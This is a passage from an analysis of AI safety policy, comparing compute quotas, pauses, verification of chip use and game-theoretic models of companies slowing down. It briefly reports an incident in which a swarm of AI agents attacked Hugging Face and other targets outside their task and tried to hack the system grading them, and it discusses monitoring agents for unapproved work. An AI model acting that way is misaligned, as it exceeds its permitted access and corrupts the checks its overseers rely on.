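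Diminishing returns are another limit. In Gan's equation for safety knowledge, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 25% speeds it up by 62%. The equation assumes square-root returns, but the general pattern of diminishing returns is plausible. A safety team that suddenly had six times as many chips would probably run out of good experiments before it ran out of compute, unless AI agents had already made compute the bottleneck in its work. Some safety work can use more chips without new ideas, though, such as monitoring a company's AI agents more closely.

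A quota might also reduce the total amount of compute that companies buy. Gan assumes that companies buy the same amount under any rule, which is reasonable in the short run because Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts. In the long run, a company that can use only 5% of its chips for new models may buy fewer chips. If its total fell by a fifth, a 25% safety share would equal 20% of the original amount, which is still far more than safety research gets now.

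Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how a company uses its chips and can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. The results therefore show what a rule could achieve if companies obeyed it. In practice, auditors would be dealing with companies that want to win, and verification technology could more easily confirm how many chips were running inference than whether an experiment was worth doing.

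### What a campaign would have to achieve

The amounts of compute are so large that a campaign for a safety quota could be a net gain for technical research in expectation, even if it would probably fail. If the campaign cost $20 million, technical research would lose $9 million, at the displacement rate of 0.45 estimated earlier for a fixed AI safety budget at Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and one percent of that is $500 million.

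If a dollar of compute is worth as much to safety research as a dollar of grants, the campaign breaks even for technical research with a 1.8% chance of moving an extra percentage point of OpenAI's compute to safety research for one year. A dollar of compute is probably worth less, because grants can pay for whatever a team lacks most, while a quota provides only chips. If it is worth a tenth as much, the campaign needs an 18% chance. Both figures would be lower if the law lasted several years or covered several companies. They would be higher if companies relabelled existing work as safety research, because only compute moved from other uses counts as a gain.

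An 18% chance is hard to reach for a 25% minimum, because that minimum would take away most of what leading companies use to compete. The same chance seems more realistic for a published minimum of 5–10%, particularly now that Anthropic has measured its own share and discussed reserving compute for safety. Campaigns for reporting thresholds and chip location checks can't count on this benefit, because a company can comply with both without giving its safety researchers any more chips.

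## Do time and enforcement make technical research worth more?

A safety quota would give researchers more chips, but a compute rule could help them even without one. It might delay dangerous models until researchers know how to control them, require companies to use what researchers discover, or fund tools that safety teams also need. If compute policy and technical research are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, then k in the earlier algebra is positive, and technical research can benefit overall even after losing some researchers.

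### Trading researchers for time

A LessWrong post from late 2024, *Should you increase AI alignment funding*, has a simple formula for comparing time with people. Its author had drafted an open letter asking for alignment funding, and a commenter had objected that stopping AI development was a better goal. The formula is:

A = T × √N

In one model, doubling the time until someone builds superintelligence doubles the total progress on alignment before then. Doubling the number of trained researchers multiplies that progress by √2, or about 1.4, because some steps take time however many people work on them. The square root is the author's very rough guess, with no data behind it.

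Suppose compute policy takes away 20% of the researchers and gives the rest 20% more time. If progress is proportional to time and to the square root of the number of researchers, the smaller group makes about 7% more progress (√0.8 × 1.2 ≈ 1.07). The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Progress compared with no policy |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.07 |
| The delay also lets newcomers train and replace everyone who left | 1.20 |
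| The delay is only 10% | 0.98 |
| Progress is proportional to the number of researchers | 0.96 |
| The people who left were twice as productive as average | 0.93 |

Going by the staffing figures, the loss would be far smaller than 20%. In the earlier illustration, 25 technical researchers moved to compute policy, and about 2% more time would make up for their lost work. With five years left, that is less than six weeks, or a day and a half for each researcher who moves. An enforced worldwide cap on training would presumably add much more time than that, but a rule that only makes companies report their training runs might add none.

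The value of time also depends on the kind of research. Hundreds of people can test existing models in parallel, so losing a fifth of them might reduce the results by nearly a fifth. Developing a new theory may take a small group years, and adding people won't speed it up much. Someone who expects alignment to depend on theory, as MIRI does, should therefore value time more highly.

The post's full formula also weights each month by how productive alignment work is with the AI systems available then. Later months probably count for more, because researchers will have better models to study and to help them. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the view that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time". On that view, a delay now is worth less than a delay later, and it could do harm if development speeds up afterwards. One commenter on *AI pause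 will likely backfire* warned that progress may partly return to its old trend after a pause, which would shorten crunch time. If a pause adds six months now but removes three at the end, when each month is worth three of today's, researchers lose the equivalent of three months' work at today's productivity.

Time is also hard to get. The LessWrong post estimates that doubling it might cost the big AI companies $5 trillion. If the number of trained researchers rose in proportion, raising alignment spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year would multiply progress by √8, or about 2.8, as much as doubling both time and researchers would. By the rough count cited earlier, funders may already be giving more than $1.6 billion this year, but the number of technical researchers is growing far more slowly than the funding.

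### What Amodei would do with the time

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was arguing for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

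Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good answer for how researchers would use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to Belrose's view that research needs capable models. But Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

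This is one executive's judgment, with no estimate of how much a year would achieve, and some readers took it as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's follow-up essay, reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also bars each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days. The rule exempts safety research, which it is meant to help, and so slows only capability research. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

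Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside companies, then adds common standards among democracies and eventually a global agreement. Most of this isn't compute policy, but he also backs chip export controls, partly because he doesn't want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown.

### Safety methods that companies can ignore

Extra time achieves little if companies don't use what researchers discover. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, takes this worry further and argues that research without regulation can do harm. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

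- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Companies with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
- Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, cautious companies adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones do.

If all four are true, every new safeguard slows the cautious companies and helps the reckless ones pull ahead. Investors then back the leaders, who build better AI and widen the gap. The author thinks that when policy is weak, weak research would be safer than strong research, because cautious companies could still compete. In the earlier algebra, T would be negative, so moving a researcher into policy would be a gain. The author would prefer to expand policy without cutting research, but would redirect research money if necessary.

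AI that helps build better AI supports the first premise, but followers also copy leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind the leader and finds that 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading. That figure follows from assumptions about how quickly the follower could catch up, not from measurement. Still, copying on anything like that scale would keep a reckless company from getting far ahead. One of the more cautious companies is also near the front now. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier.

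The author thinks the weakest premise may be that caution slows companies. Recent events support it in the short run. While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But an unsafe company may suffer a failure that sets it back more than caution would, and better research could make safety tests cheaper. Business customers may also pay more for a safer product, though they tend to worry about leaked data, which has little to do with catastrophe.

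The third premise is hard to dispute, but the gap between cautious and reckless companies may be small. Amodei says that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The argument depends most on uneven adoption, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that by 2024 three leading companies had published detailed commitments to add protections as their models became more dangerous, and sixteen had announced that they would adopt something similar. After Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic, Amazon,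 Microsoft and Google are working on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Competition for staff may explain some of this. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

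Companies are less likely to keep safeguards that take a lot of time or money. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It also reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Companies seem willing to copy practices that take little time or money or help with recruitment, but much less willing to copy one that delays them by weeks.

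Research into costly safeguards therefore gains most from enforcement. Suppose five companies each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and researchers find a method that halves it. If only two companies adopt the method, the total risk falls from about 20% to 16%. If a law makes all five adopt it, the total falls to 10%, so the same discovery reduces risk by two and a half times as much. Voluntary adoption would do net harm only if it raised the risk at each of the other three companies above about 5.3%, perhaps because they rushed to exploit their rivals' delay. That is possible, but the post doesn't show that it is likely.

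Existing compute thresholds provide little of this benefit, because the state laws that use them mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices, and a company can disclose weak ones. Amodei defends starting with disclosure, arguing that rules written before the risks were clear could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Regulators need research on which methods work before they can require any. This is a reason not to move everyone into policy, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also opposes doing so, though it supports significant effort on restraint.

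### Checking what chips are doing

If a law requires a safety method, or two countries agree to slow AI development, somebody has to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys technical ways to do this for international agreements, including chip tracking and on-site inspections. It covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, so it leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to cheat and whether governments would let inspectors in.

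Verification technology lets an outsider confirm a claim about what chips or models are doing. One possible design reruns small samples of a data centre's work. Suppose two countries agree that a data centre may run finished models for customers but may not train new ones:

1. The operator declares which model the chips are running.
2. Devices on the network cables record a fingerprint of the data going in and out of each group of chips. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would change the code.
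3. Inspectors choose moments at random, and the operator loads the stored data for those moments into a sealed computer that both countries trust.
4. The sealed computer checks the data against the fingerprints and reruns the declared model on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the chips were doing what the operator said.

Secret training would fail the test because it produces different outputs. Inspectors wouldn't have to rerun much to catch it. If the operator spent 1% of the time on secret training and the inspectors tested 300 random moments, they would have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

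Much of this is computer security that AI companies need anyway. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on work in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine that processes it, and in attestation, which uses hardware to verify what software a machine is running. Companies could use both to protect their models from theft. A safety team could use the fingerprints to check whether its own AI agents had run unapproved work or copied a model outside the company. Evaluators could confirm that the model a company is running is the one they tested. Counting chips and checking their location help safety research much less.

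Engineers still have to build a sealed computer that rival governments would both trust, and cable devices that a determined state couldn't tamper with. Two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so a test that reruns samples has to tolerate small mismatches without letting an operator hide work in them. Rerunning samples can't reveal chips that the operator never declared, or show whether a declared experiment is for safety or capability.

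### When companies would slow down by themselves

AI companies can sometimes restrain themselves without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and other preparation, rises at a steady rate. When the more capable company's AI is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

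In the simplest version, the risk is the same at any level above the threshold. Write λ for this risk and g for the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. When the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
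- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing isn't.

When α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45, companies race if safety progresses at half their top speed, because λ is below the lower limit of 0.5. If safety progresses at 80% of their top speed, λ is above the upper limit of 0.4, so racing forever is no longer stable. Technical research can therefore make companies willing to slow down without any rule, because a company that stays at the threshold gives up less growth.

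Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress, g, as fixed, but a policy that drew researchers away from safety work would lower it. In the example, keeping pace stops being stable once g falls below 0.55. If g started at 0.6 and followed the square-root formula, losing about 16% of researchers would bring it down to 0.55. That loss is roughly four times the 25 people in the earlier illustration.

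Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can develop models internally for some time before anyone else finds out can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With α and β as before, a discount rate of 3 and λ = 0.75, the longest delay at which both companies would still cooperate is about 0.27 time units when g is 0.5 and about 0.83 when g is 0.6. A modest improvement in safety research thus roughly triples the delay. Compute monitoring could also help by revealing large training runs sooner, which would shorten the actual delay.

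Elon Musk's suggestion has this problem. Outlook India reports that he expects research to continue but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would widen the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see. It would also give safety researchers little extra time, because the models they most need to understand would keep improving.

### Rivals abroad

A rule that applies in only one country may push development to others. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

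In Gan's main scenario, a leading country that stopped completely would stay ahead for 12 months, twice its six-month lead, because the follower has less and less left to copy. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Chip controls could therefore give safety researchers in the leading country more time, but only if that country uses its advantage to slow down.

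In this model, some rules that make the leading country safer increase the danger to the world. Two examples are a monthly limit on catastrophe risk and a waiting period before new models can help with research. Both slow the leader late in development, when the follower, whose systems are highly capable but less safe, can catch up. Amodei wants a waiting period like this, though a fairly short one.

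A joint pause looks much better. In Gan's scenario, a one-year joint pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower also finishes, using its weaker safety research, the probability is still 79% even with a two-year joint pause. So time at the frontier may achieve very little unless the follower also uses what researchers learn.

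A pause also gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Suppose, as Gan does for illustration, that a country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1 and successful cheating at 3.2. If it thinks it has a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, so it gains nothing by cheating even though inspectors are far from certain to catch it. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster and faster, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

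| Terms of the pause | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't hold from the start |

The exact number of months depends on invented values, but the table shows why compute policy and technical research might depend on each other, because safety research makes cooperation more valuable and better verification technology makes it easier to enforce. Even the longest delay in the table is much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

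### Danger while waiting

Pausing development doesn't remove the danger from models that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, a company that stops above the safety threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Suppose building the next AI model would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would have been, as in Gan's model. If the current AI model starts with a risk of 1% a month, waiting a year before building the next one lowers the combined risk to about 14%. At 2% a month, waiting does not lower the risk. At 3%, the combined risk rises to about 26%, because the year of waiting is more dangerous than building the next model immediately.

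A pause therefore works best if it starts while existing models are still fairly safe. A government that starts one later could also restrict the use of existing models, but people would then lose services that most proposals leave alone. 80,000 Hours stresses that a halt on more powerful AI would let everyone keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
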